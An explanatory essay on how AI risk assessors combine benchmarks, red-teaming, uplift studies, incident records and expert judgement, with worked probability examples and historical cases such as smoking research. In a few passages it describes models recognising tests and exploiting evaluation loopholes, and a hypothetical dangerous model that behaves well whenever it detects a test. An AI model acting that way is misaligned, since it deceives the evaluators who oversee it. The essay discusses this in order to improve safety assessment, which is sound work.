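# Combining different kinds of evidence in AI risk assessment, and when their agreement confirms a conclusion

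## Kinds of evidence about AI risk and what it means to combine them

AI risk assessment means estimating what harm an AI system could cause, how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. Developers do it before they release a model, and regulators do it when they check developers' claims. Both rely on very different kinds of evidence, such as test scores, experiments with volunteers, records of past attacks and the opinions of specialists. One source is rarely enough to reach a conclusion, so assessors combine several and tend to become more confident when the sources agree. This confidence is sometimes justified, but sources can also agree because they share a mistake.

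One question in AI risk assessment is whether a serious cyberattack becomes more likely if a company releases a new model that writes and runs code well. A "serious" attack could mean one that shuts down a hospital network within the next twelve months, and "more likely" here means compared with a world in which attackers have only the older tools.

The question so far concerns only likelihood, but risk also includes severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition in the international safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. By that definition, a model's hacking skill is a source of risk rather than a risk in itself, and a score that measures the skill is an input to a risk estimate. Whether hackers disable a hospital's systems also depends on who wants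 to attack the hospital and how well it defends itself.

### What an assessor can learn from each evidence type

An evidence type is a class of evidence produced in the same way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 specialists to list the field's unsolved problems. It divides the available data into experimental, historical and expert data.

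Most of the experimental data comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set procedure, often automatic, for scoring AI models. A cyberattack benchmark might require a model to break into practice machines. A high score is good evidence that the model has the capability, but poor evidence of how often anyone would use it or with what effect, since no security team defends the practice machine and the model has no motive. Benchmarks also reach saturation, when most new models get nearly everything right and the scores no longer distinguish between them. Another concern is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is, or may be, being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before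 release.

Red-teaming is more open-ended. Testers act as attackers and try anything they can think of to get harmful help from the model or defeat its safeguards. A single success proves that this is possible, while failure shows only that these testers didn't manage it in the time they had.

An uplift study is an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without AI help. It comes closer to answering the question about the hospital because it measures the difference the model makes to a person. But the people are recruits, the target is artificial, and a study that lasts a few days cannot reproduce a criminal group's patience. Standards for such studies are still being developed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the first public draft of its guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November 2026, with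 comments open until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI.

Historical data comes mostly from records of incidents with real attackers and victims, including databases of past attacks, threat intelligence reports, and the security analyses that AI companies publish. According to Bengio and colleagues, company analyses indicate that criminals and groups associated with states already use AI tools in cyber operations. But the records usually lack the detail an assessor wants most. Jackson and colleagues note that the common portals for tracking software vulnerabilities typically do not record what AI contributed, that damage figures vary widely between sources, and that selective reporting distorts the picture. They also expect that as attackers come to use AI routinely, nobody will have good data on attacks without it for comparison, and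 experiments with recruited participants may be the only way left to estimate uplift. Incident records also cannot cover unreleased models.

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining numerical estimates from experts. A facilitator might ask ten security specialists for the probability that a hospital attack succeeds with the new model's help, have them explain their reasons, and ask again. This can provide estimates where no measurements exist, but it is slow and expensive, and few people know both hospital networks and frontier AI. Experts also need something to base their numbers on, and Jackson and colleagues observe that they struggle to give informed judgements without evaluations or real incidents. An expert panel may therefore agree with a benchmark because the experts based their estimates on its results.

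Risk models and qualitative ratings fall outside this three-part division because they organise data rather than supply it. A risk model describes the steps from a hazard to a harm, with a probability or quantity for each step. An assessor who builds one for the hospital attack has to write down what must happen, in what order, and where each number comes from. The model covers only the routes the assessor thought of. A qualitative rating expresses a judgement as a word, such as "low" or "critical". It is quick and can include considerations that nobody knows how to measure, but two people who both write "moderate" may have quite different probabilities in mind.

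### Why assessors have to reach one judgement

Somebody has to decide whether to release the model, so it isn't enough for an assessor to list all these results and leave readers to interpret them. A company can delay the model or open it to a few vetted users first, but these are also decisions that depend on whether the risk is acceptable. The decision can't always wait for better data. Capabilities grow quickly and evidence about risks comes slowly, so governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

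EU law now requires such an answer. The AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those that may pose "systemic risks" of large-scale harm, including through cyber offence. The EU's AI Office began enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Amendments in 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but not these duties, according to the National Law Review.

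A separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, describes how a provider should carry out the assessment. The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission has confirmed it as an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Under the Code's stated objectives, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

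The procedure is in the Code's chapter on safety and security (the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an unofficial web copy). Signatories first gather information that isn't specific to the model, from sources such as incident databases and expert panels. They then evaluate the model, with methods such as benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies. Next they model the risk and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate may be a single word, a probability distribution or a risk matrix, which is a table that gives a risk rating for each combination of likelihood and severity bands. Finally, they compare the result with acceptance criteria set in advance, leave a safety margin for errors in the assessment, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.

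The Code covers nearly every type of evidence described above and requires one decision at the end, but it gives much less guidance on how to get from the evidence to the decision. Signatories must use risk modelling and risk estimation methods that are at least "state of the art", but as Jackson and colleagues point out, the Code does not specify those methods, and specialists have reached no consensus on them. From the same evidence, one company could report a "moderate" risk for the hospital attack and another a probability of 3 to 5 percent a year, and the Code would allow both formats. There is also some tension in the text, because signatories must define their risk tiers by what the model can do, while adding risk estimates to the definition is optional. A company could therefore estimate the risk with great care and then base its decision mostly on a capability threshold, although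 capability, on the definition that Touzet and colleagues use, is only an input.

American rules leave at least as much open. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, meaning risk that could contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It leaves the method largely to developers. The main federal document is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023 for voluntary use and now under revision. Its central part, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For measuring, it allows quantitative, qualitative or mixed-method tools but doesn't say what to do when they disagree.

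### Pooling, chaining and triangulation

People use "combining evidence" to mean at least three operations. Agreement means something different in each, and most confusion about converging evidence comes from mistaking one operation for another. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

Pooling merges several estimates of the same quantity into one. Suppose five experts put the chance of a serious hospital attack next year at 2, 5, 5, 10 and 30 percent. The mean is 10.4 percent and the median is 5 percent, so using the mean instead of the median roughly doubles the estimate. Pooling is useful because individual errors partly cancel. It doesn't correct an error that all five experts share, and readers can't tell from the pooled figure whether there is one.

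Chaining joins evidence about different steps of one causal path. Suppose 200 groups a year try to attack a hospital network. One attempt in ten gets in, one in five of those reaches the critical systems, and one in twenty of those does serious damage. The expected number of seriously damaging attacks is then 200 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years. If a new AI model raises the chance of getting in to 0.15 and the chance of then reaching the critical systems to 0.3, the expected number more than doubles, to 0.45 a year.

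A risk model can combine different kinds of evidence in this way. The number of groups might come from incident records, the chance of getting in from an uplift study, and the chance of serious damage from expert elicitation. Because each source informs a different step, none can confirm or contradict another, and having several sources doesn't mean that several methods converged on the final figure. If the experts' estimate for the last step is ten times too high, the final figure will be too, however good the uplift study was.

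Multiplying the estimates also treats the steps as more independent than they are. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it from defenders, so an assessor who has underestimated the first ability has probably underestimated the second, and the two errors multiply. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume, with little justification, that their parameters are independent. Accounting for correlations takes a lot of work, because a risk model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten has forty-five.

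Triangulation means testing one conclusion with methods whose likely errors differ. Suppose the conclusion is that a new model helps unskilled attackers break into networks. A benchmark may exaggerate the help, because practice machines are tidier than real ones. An uplift study may understate it, because the volunteers have had little time to learn to use the model. Incident records, available once the model has been out for a while, may also understate it, because victims seldom know what software the intruder used. If all three still indicate real help, a sceptic has to explain away each result separately. The agreement is therefore a reason for more confidence in the conclusion, one that neither pooling nor chaining provides.

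An assessor can use the same evidence in any of the three ways. For example, they can average expert estimates, use them as one step in a chain, or compare them with a laboratory result on the same point. How strongly agreement supports a conclusion depends on which of these the assessor did.

### How far one result should move a judgement

Triangulation still requires a measure of how strong each piece of evidence is. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false.

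Suppose an assessor starts with a 20 percent probability that the new model gives unskilled attackers substantial help. In odds, that is 1 to 4. An uplift study then finds that volunteers with the model broke into clearly more practice networks than volunteers without it. The assessor thinks such a result would have a 60 percent chance of turning up if the model does give substantial help, and a 15 percent chance if it does not, through luck or an unusually easy task. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.15 = 4. The rule for updating is

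new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

which gives 1/4 × 4 = 1, or even odds. The probability has gone from 20 to 50 percent.

An impressive result can be very weak evidence if the ratio is close to 1. On a saturated benchmark, for example, a dangerous model might have a 95 percent chance of a top score and a harmless one a 90 percent chance. The ratio is then about 1.06, so a top score should barely change the assessor's estimate of whether the model is dangerous.

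Figures like 60 and 15 percent are the weak point because they are usually somebody's judgement. It would help to know that person's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Weather forecasters can check theirs every day, but for catastrophic AI risks there is almost nothing to check against because, as Jackson and colleagues note, the events that the risk models are supposed to anticipate have not occurred. A ratio of 4 in this field is best read as "clearly more than 1, probably less than 10".

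Suppose red-teamers also get useful attack help from the model, and this result alone has a likelihood ratio of 3. The assessor may multiply again, to odds of 3 to 1 and a probability of 75 percent, only if the two results are conditionally independent. This means that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one result doesn't change the probability of the other. That condition fails if the red-teamers worked on the same unusually easy practice networks as the volunteers. Once the volunteers had succeeded, the red-teamers were likely to succeed too, whether or not the model is any use against a real hospital, so the probability should stay close to 50 percent.

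## The conditions under which agreement strengthens a conclusion

In the hospital example, the red-teamers' success added almost nothing because the volunteers had already succeeded on the same easy practice networks. To see the general rule, call the hypothesis H and the two results E1 and E2. The strength of the two results together is the likelihood ratio

P(E1 and E2 | H) / P(E1 and E2 | not H),

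where the upright bar means "given". By the rules of probability, this equals

[P(E1 | H) / P(E1 | not H)] × [P(E2 | H and E1) / P(E2 | not H and E1)].

The first bracket is the likelihood ratio of the first result. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio of the second result, E2, for someone who already knows the first. If the sources are conditionally independent, the second bracket equals the ordinary likelihood ratio of E2, and the assessor can multiply the two results' ordinary ratios. Otherwise, multiplying them gives the right answer only by coincidence.

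Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, prove that two conditionally independent results which each favour a hypothesis always favour it more strongly together than either does alone. The results must be independent both on the assumption that the hypothesis is true and on the assumption that it is false, but they can be correlated when neither is assumed. Stegenga and Menon borrow an example from the philosopher Branden Fitelson, in which a newspaper and a radio station report on the same baseball game. The reports nearly always match because both depend on what happened in the game, and this kind of correlation is harmless. But if the newspaper's reporter had stayed at home and copied the score from the radio, the reports would not be conditionally independent.

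### A shared flaw limits what agreement can show

Suppose a safe AI model passes every safety test, while a dangerous one passes each test with probability 0.2, independently of its other results. (These figures are invented, as are those in the worked examples below unless a source is named.) One pass then favours "safe" by 1 / 0.2, or 5 to 1, two passes by 25 to 1, and three by 125 to 1.

Now add a 10 percent chance of a shared flaw that lets a dangerous model pass everything. Evaluation awareness would be such a flaw in a dangerous model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test. The probability that a dangerous model passes n tests is now

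0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ,

and the ratio in favour of "safe" is 1 divided by this number. The table starts from a 20 percent prior probability that the model is dangerous.

| Tests passed | Ratio for "safe", no flaw | Ratio for "safe", 10% chance of flaw | Probability of danger, no flaw | Probability of danger, 10% chance of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.6 | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 25 | 7.4 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
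| 3 | 125 | 9.3 | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| 10 | about 9.8 million | 10.0 | almost 0 | 2.4% |

Further tests can never raise the ratio above 10, because a dangerous model always has at least a 10 percent chance of passing them all. The first pass raises the ratio nearly as much as it would without the flaw, but the third multiplies it by only 1.27 instead of 5. If the model is dangerous, the probability that it passed all three tests because of the flaw is 0.1 / 0.1072, or 93 percent. An assessor who ignores the flaw would put the probability of danger after three passes at 0.2 percent, when it is about 13 times that.

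A fourth test of a different kind helps much more than another of the same kind. Suppose it has its own 10 percent chance of a flaw, independent of the flaw in the first three. A pass on this test has a ratio of 3.6 by itself, and the assessor can multiply this by the ratio from the first three tests to get about 33 to 1. A fourth test of the same kind would have raised the ratio only to 9.9. Epidemiologists' rules for triangulation likewise call for methods with different biases.

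Looking for the flaw directly also helps. If the search halves the flaw's probability from 10 to 5 percent, the ratio after three passes rises to about 17, which is higher than the original tests could reach however many times the assessor ran them. But this probability is the hardest number for the assessor to measure, because a dangerous model that benefits from the flaw produces exactly the same test results as a safe model.

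### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

The limit in this example is a special case of a more general problem with very small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's authors could have made a mistake, so their figure is really the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the probability a reader needs is

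P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the reader gives the argument a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of a catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The second term is then one in a million, and the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

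The same formula gives the 2.4 percent at the bottom of the table. If the tests had no flaw, an endless run of passes would bring the probability of danger to zero. If the flaw exists, the passes carry no information and the probability of danger stays at 20 percent. An unbroken run of passes is more likely with the flaw than without it, so the run slightly raises the probability that the flaw exists, from 10 to about 12 percent. Multiplying 0.12 by 0.20 gives 2.4 percent.

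Assuming that only one argument in a thousand fails may be too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They treat this rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. The figure is a rough guide at best, since journals also retract some papers for misconduct and error rates may differ between fields.

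Doubt about an argument can lower most estimates of the probability of a catastrophe as easily as raise them. But if an argument puts the probability at one in a billion, nearly any alternative would raise the estimate, because there is hardly any room below it. For an estimate of 10 percent, the correction would usually be too small to matter. The formula is therefore relevant mostly to claims that a very bad outcome is extremely unlikely, which a developer might want to make about a new model.

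Ord and colleagues accept that no argument can remove the possibility of its own failure, but they point out that a second, independent argument can shrink it. Their division of possible errors into three parts helps to show when a second argument is independent. The background theory may be inadequate, the model built from it may leave out something important, or somebody may have made a mistake in the calculation. The chance that the whole argument is sound is

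P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

With values of 0.99 for the theory, 0.95 for the model and 0.98 for the calculation, the product is about 0.92, so there is an 8 percent chance of a flaw. If a second team repeats the calculation from the same model and gets the same answer, this can at most rule out an error in the calculation. That leaves a 6 percent chance of a flaw, most of it from the model that both teams used. Agreement between two teams that built their own models is much stronger evidence, though both may have learnt the same mistaken theory.

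### What makes two sources independent

Scientists relied on agreement between methods long before anyone wrote down these formulas. Early in the twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared several ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. The methods involved very different substances and phenomena but gave similar answers. The philosopher Wesley Salmon later wrote that such agreement would be a miracle if matter were not made of atoms and molecules.

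In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt described a general procedure he called robustness analysis. An investigator tries to detect, measure or derive the same thing in several independent ways and looks for what stays the same across them. The investigator then works out how far the agreement extends and tries to explain where it breaks down. Wimsatt used the term "pseudorobustness" for agreement between methods that only seem independent.

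Stegenga and Menon describe the case of the mesosome, a structure that biologists in the 1950s and 1960s believed they had found inside bacteria. They saw it with electron microscopes and light microscopes, after preserving the bacteria in several ways, and went on to purify it and study its function. Most scientists now think the mesosome was an artefact. The methods shared a technique for preparing the samples, so an error in that technique could show up under every microscope.

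A conclusion can be true even when agreement between different kinds of evidence gives it little support. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty argued that genes are made of DNA. They had six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that turned one type of bacterium into another, including its chemical composition, molecular weight and response to different enzymes. Critics replied that all six tests used samples purified in the same way, and that the samples might contain up to 5 percent protein, too little for the chemical tests to detect. If so, the protein could have caused the change. The shared purification method was a real weakness in the evidence, even though genes did turn out to be made of DNA.

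Many philosophers have concluded from such cases that evidence is independent if the methods use different materials, assumptions or theories. Stegenga and Menon call this ontic independence and argue that it is not enough. In their counterexample, half the suspects in a murder are from La Jolla, California. The detective finds one of the murderer's blond hairs and some of the murderer's type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60 percent are blond and 60 percent have type A blood, while both figures are 40 percent among the other suspects. Either clue alone has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50 to 60 percent. Multiplying the ratios would raise it to 69 percent.

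But only 20 percent of the La Jolla suspects have both features, against 40 percent of the others. The true ratio for the two clues together is therefore 0.2 / 0.4, or one half, and the probability falls to 33 percent. The dependence comes from how the features are distributed among the suspects, even though both laboratory tests are sound and share no method. Stegenga and Menon admit that the example is contrived and don't claim such cases are common. It shows that independence depends on the hypothesis and on the facts of the case, so an assessor can't establish it just by listing how the methods differ.

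They also allow sources to share some assumptions. Two microscopes may both depend on the theory of optics, but that theory is so well established that nobody needs to worry about it. Shared assumptions matter only when they have a real chance of being false. For a set of AI safety tests, that would include the assumption that the model behaves in the tests as it would in use, but not the laws of arithmetic.

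Robert Hudson, a critic of robustness analysis, argues that scientists gave up the mesosome because they came to trust one method more than the others, and that the number of methods that agreed had little to do with it. Jonah Schupbach, another critic, questions the assumption of conditional independence, because "the hypothesis is false" usually covers many possibilities, some of which would also produce agreement. If the hypothesis is false, the first result makes those possibilities more likely, and so makes the second result more likely too. The shared flaw in the safety tests has this effect, since "dangerous" covers both models that the tests can catch and models that they can't. Stegenga and Menon reply that conditional independence is still sufficient where it holds, but they accept that researchers often can't tell whether it does, and that the gain in confidence may be modest.

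Agreement between theoretical models is even more controversial. The biologist Richard Levins defended it in 1966, writing that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". He meant that if several models simplify the world in different ways but reach the same result, the result probably doesn't come from the simplifications. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that this would be confirmation without any observation, and Nancy Cartwright called such arguments in economics crude inductions. This is a serious objection for risk models. If five models of the hospital attack all put the risk at about 1 percent a year, we learn that the figure doesn't depend on the details in which the models differ. But their agreement doesn't test the assumptions they share, and it adds no new data about hospitals.

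### Whether more varied evidence is always better

The advice so far has been to prefer evidence from a different source to more evidence from the same one. It rests on what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Bovens and Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that this thesis, long considered obvious, can fail.

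Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an AI model can break into hospital networks, and a testing lab reports that it can. The assessor may ask the same lab to repeat the test or ask a second, equally trustworthy lab to run it. In Bovens and Hartmann's probability model, a lab is either perfectly reliable or worthless. Assume that each lab has a 20 percent chance of being reliable, and that a worthless lab gives a positive report 20 percent of the time, whatever the truth.

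Two positive reports from the same lab have this likelihood ratio:

(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2²) / (0.8 × 0.2²) = 7.25.

With two labs, the ratio is

(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2)² / (0.8 × 0.2)² = 5.06.

The assessor ends up 88 percent confident when both reports come from one lab and 84 percent confident when they come from two, so the less varied evidence is stronger. A lab that reports at random and seldom gives a positive result would rarely give two in a row, so two positives from a single lab raise the probability that it is reliable from 20 to 76 percent. When the two reports come from different labs, the probability that each lab is reliable rises only to 46 percent.

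In this model, two positive reports from the same source support a conclusion more than one from each of two sources when (1 − a)(1 − r) is more than one half, where r is the chance that a source is reliable and a is the chance that a worthless source gives a positive report. This requires both a and r to be below one half. Somebody who thinks labs are more likely to be reliable than not should therefore ask a second lab rather than ask the first one again.

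The result depends on what a worthless source does when it repeats a test. Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, objects to treating its reports as random and assumes a systematic bias instead. For example, a faulty lab's scoring script might mark every attempt as a success every time it runs. Suppose 20 percent of faulty labs always report "yes" and the rest always report "no". One positive report gives a likelihood ratio of 0.36 / 0.16 = 2.25. A second report from the same lab doesn't change the ratio, because the lab would always repeat its first answer. Positive reports from two separate labs still give 5.06. Under this assumption, two fully independent sources always confirm a conclusion more strongly than one source used twice.

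Claveau also modelled partly independent sources, such as two labs that use some of the same software. In this model, making the sources slightly more independent could weaken the confirmation, but only if the sources were at least 82 percent likely to be unreliable.

Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argues that the problem is Claveau's measure of partial independence. For some settings it produces negative probabilities, which are impossible. For example, when sources have a 2.5 percent chance of being reliable, it can assign a probability of about −0.03 percent to one source being reliable while the other always says "yes". Landes proposes a simpler measure that is effectively a mixture of full dependence and full independence. At the halfway point, there is a 50 percent chance that the labs have exactly the same faults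 and a 50 percent chance that their faults are unconnected. The likelihood ratio in the lab example is then 2.25 with full dependence, 2.6 at the halfway point and 5.06 with full independence. On this measure, confirmation in Claveau's model always rises as independence increases, and his counterexamples disappear.

Landes does not claim to have vindicated the thesis. Bovens and Hartmann's counterexample still holds, because it compares one source with two fully independent ones and so needs no measure of partial independence. The proof also covers only two pieces of evidence and one way of measuring independence.

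Agreement still fails to strengthen a conclusion in some other cases. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier also allow for biased sources, but they distinguish between varying the source and varying what it tests. Suppose a lab tests whether a model is a capable attacker by reporting whether it can solve certain very hard hacking challenges. A capable model can solve each challenge with probability 0.33, and a weak one with probability 0.01. The lab is reliable with probability 0.75, and a third of unreliable labs always report success. If the initial probability that the model is capable is 50 percent, one positive report raises it to 79 percent. If the same lab then reports success on a second, different challenge, the probability falls to 67 percent.

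The second success, surprisingly, counts against the model's ability. Even a capable model would solve both challenges only about 11 percent of the time, while there was an 8 percent chance from the start that the lab was stuck on "yes". After two successes, a broken lab is therefore the more likely explanation, with a probability of 67 percent. If the lab had reported twice on the same challenge, the assessor would have learnt nothing from the second report and stayed at 79 percent.

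Using separate labs doesn't always solve this. In another of Claveau and Grenier's examples, the assessor ends up 85 percent confident if two independent labs report on the same challenge and 79 percent confident if they report on different ones. The second lab helps more by checking the first lab's surprising result than by adding a result that would be improbable even for a capable model.

These failures depend on a capable model being less likely to solve a given challenge than a weak model is to fail it. The hardest benchmarks probably meet this condition when they are new. Across all possible parameter values, in 28 percent of cases with a single source and 18 percent with two independent sources, testing the same thing twice supports a conclusion more strongly than testing two different things. These are shares of the possible values, and nobody knows how often real assessments have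 them. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is a useful rule of thumb with exceptions.

*Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, by Osimani and Landes, models sources that are neither perfect nor worthless, as most real sources are. A good source makes occasional errors. A biased source, such as a medical study whose sponsor wants the drug to succeed, gives positive reports too often but still responds somewhat to the truth. In this model, repeating a study is better than commissioning an independent one only if a positive result has a higher likelihood ratio, and so is stronger evidence, when it comes from a biased study than from an unbiased one. The probability that the study is biased doesn't affect which option is better.

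Two positive results from one source can support a conclusion more strongly than two from independent sources, but the range of conditions looks narrow. Suppose an unbiased study detects a real effect 80 percent of the time and reports a false one 5 percent of the time, so a positive result is 16 times as likely when the effect is real. A biased study that always detects a real effect has a higher ratio only if its false positive rate is below 6.25 percent. If that rate is 6 percent and any given study has an even chance of being biased, the ratio is about 269 for two positives from one source and 268 for two from independent sources. No assessor would need to worry about a difference this small.

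An assessor therefore needs to know how a source would behave if it were faulty. A human grader who guesses may guess differently next time, so repeating the test can expose the problem. A faulty scoring script will keep making the same mistake, and only a different script or a person reading the transcripts is likely to catch it.

### Safety arguments with two legs

Engineers who have to show that software is safe enough to control dangerous equipment often use a two-legged argument, in which two different lines of reasoning support the same claim. The first leg might be a long run of tests without a failure, and the second a mathematical check that the program meets its specification. They hope that if one leg rests on a false assumption, the other will still hold.

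Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, built a probability model of a two-legged argument for an idealised safety system. In one plausible example, adding the second leg reduced the doubt about the claim to a third of what it had been with one leg. That is a useful reduction, but far smaller than multiplying the doubts as if the legs were independent would suggest. If each leg alone left a 3 percent doubt, for instance, multiplying would give 0.09 percent, while a reduction to a third leaves 1 percent.

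Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which adding a second leg that fully supported the claim reduced confidence in it. This could happen, for example, in the same way that the second hacking success counted against the model. Complete proofs and spotless test records are hard to obtain for complicated software, so a reviewer who receives both from the same team may wonder whether the team checked anything properly. That doubt would weaken both legs. They take no position on how often such reversals occur when experts judge real systems. Their result is still a reason to write down what each leg assumes, since a reviewer can't tell from two favourable verdicts alone whether they support each other.

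### Correlation neglect

People often overlook dependence between sources even when they have all the information they need to correct for it. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment that tested this. Participants earned more money for more accurate estimates of an unknown number. Four computers each produced an independent estimate that was right on average but contained random error. One group saw these four estimates. The other group saw the first computer's estimate and three reports, each the average of that estimate and one of the other three.

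The second group knew how the reports were produced and could work back to the original estimates. Suppose the first computer gives 1,000 and the other three give 200 each. The average of the four estimates is 400. The second group would see 1,000 and three reports of 600. Averaging those four numbers gives 700, because the first computer's estimate is included in every report and so carries five eighths of the weight instead of a quarter. The three reports are also identical, which could make 600 look well supported, although none of the computers produced it.

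Many participants treated the reports more or less as if they were independent, so their estimates moved too far towards the first computer's. Others corrected for the overlap. Most participants could do the arithmetic, and the main difficulty was noticing that a correction was needed. When Enke and Zimmermann drew attention to the overlap and to the original estimates behind the reports, participants' answers improved considerably.

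## Smoking, hormone therapy and Iraq's weapons: agreement tested by later events

Participants in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment knew how the reports overlapped. Outside a laboratory, people have to find any overlap themselves, and they may not learn for years whether they missed some. Three cases show how this can turn out. By the late 1950s, several kinds of evidence indicated that smoking causes lung cancer, and later research confirmed it. In the 1990s, population studies and biological reasoning both suggested that hormone therapy protects women from heart disease, but a large trial found no such benefit. In 2002, US intelligence agencies cited several sources for their judgement that Iraq had biological weapons, but investigators found none after the invasion.

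### Rules for triangulation

Epidemiologists look for the causes of disease in populations. They often can't run experiments, because it would be unethical to expose people to a suspected harm such as smoking, so they rely on studies that each have some weakness. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) sets out minimum rules for combining such studies. Researchers should compare at least two approaches whose main sources of bias are unrelated. All the approaches should address the same causal question, and the comparison should allow for differences in when and for how long people were exposed to the suspected cause. Researchers should also name the likely bias of each approach and, where they can, say which way it would push the result. Ideally, some of the biases push in opposite directions.

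The best time to do this is before the results arrive, because someone who starts from the results can nearly always think of a bias that would explain the unwelcome ones. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* describes triangulation as mainly prospective, with researchers choosing complementary methods and then interpreting the results together.

Lawlor and colleagues apply the rules to whether breastfeeding makes children less likely to become overweight. Breastfed children in Britain do tend to be thinner, but better-off British mothers are also more likely to breastfeed, which could exaggerate the effect. In a group of poorer countries, where better-off mothers were equally or less likely to breastfeed, the link with weight disappeared. The researchers also checked whether breastfeeding was linked to pigeons getting into the family's home,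 which it can't plausibly affect. Pigeons had got into fewer breastfed children's homes, and this link was as strong as the one with obesity. A trial in Belarus randomly assigned about 17,000 mothers to usual care or to a programme that greatly increased breastfeeding, and the programme made no difference to the children's weight for height at six or eleven. The evidence points to no meaningful effect, although the British figures alone would have suggested one.

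Applying several statistical methods to the same data does not count as triangulation under these rules. If the data lack a good measure of family income, every method will fail to account for it, and the similar answers are likely to be wrong in the same way. Two different study designs can also share a bias. Suppose one study gives people a cholesterol-lowering drug and another follows people with a gene variant that acts on the same biological pathway. If that pathway affects the heart other than through cholesterol, both studies' estimates of cholesterol's effect will be wrong.

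### Smoking and lung cancer

The early evidence on smoking came from case-control studies, which compare the past habits of people who have a disease with those of people who do not. Doll and Hill reviewed several small studies of this kind in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950) before presenting their own. In an American study, 14.6 percent of 82 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 23.9 percent of 522 men with other cancers. A British study found almost as many non-smokers among 82 lung cancer patients as in the comparison group (8 against 11), but twice as many heavy smokers (28 against 14). Doll and Hill thought none of these studies conclusive, although all of them found an association between smoking and lung cancer.

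More case-control studies followed. Korteweg (1956) wrote in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations* that such studies invariably implicated smoking, but that there was a serious objection to their comparison groups. Patients in hospital with other diseases may smoke less or more than the general population. People with lung cancer may also remember their smoking differently once they suspect it made them ill. Further case-control studies could have had the same faults.

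Researchers therefore turned to cohort studies, which record people's habits first and then track who falls ill, so a later cancer can't distort anyone's memory. *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (1959) describes three such studies, begun in response to the complaint about bias. In one of them, Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn followed 187,783 American men. Lilienfeld's *The Case Against the Cigarette* gives the yearly death rates from lung cancer as 12.8 per 100,000 among non-smokers and 127.2 among cigarette smokers. Harold Dorn's study of 249,000 holders of US government life insurance also found about a tenfold difference.

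Cohort studies may have their own bias. The statistician Joseph Berkson objected that the non-smokers who entered them might have been unusually healthy, which would make smokers look worse by comparison. If the non-smokers' advantage came only from how people entered the study, it should have faded with time, and the death rates of the two groups should have moved closer together. But Zwahlen (2009) explains in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* that the link between smoking and lung cancer was stronger in the later part of the study than in the early part.

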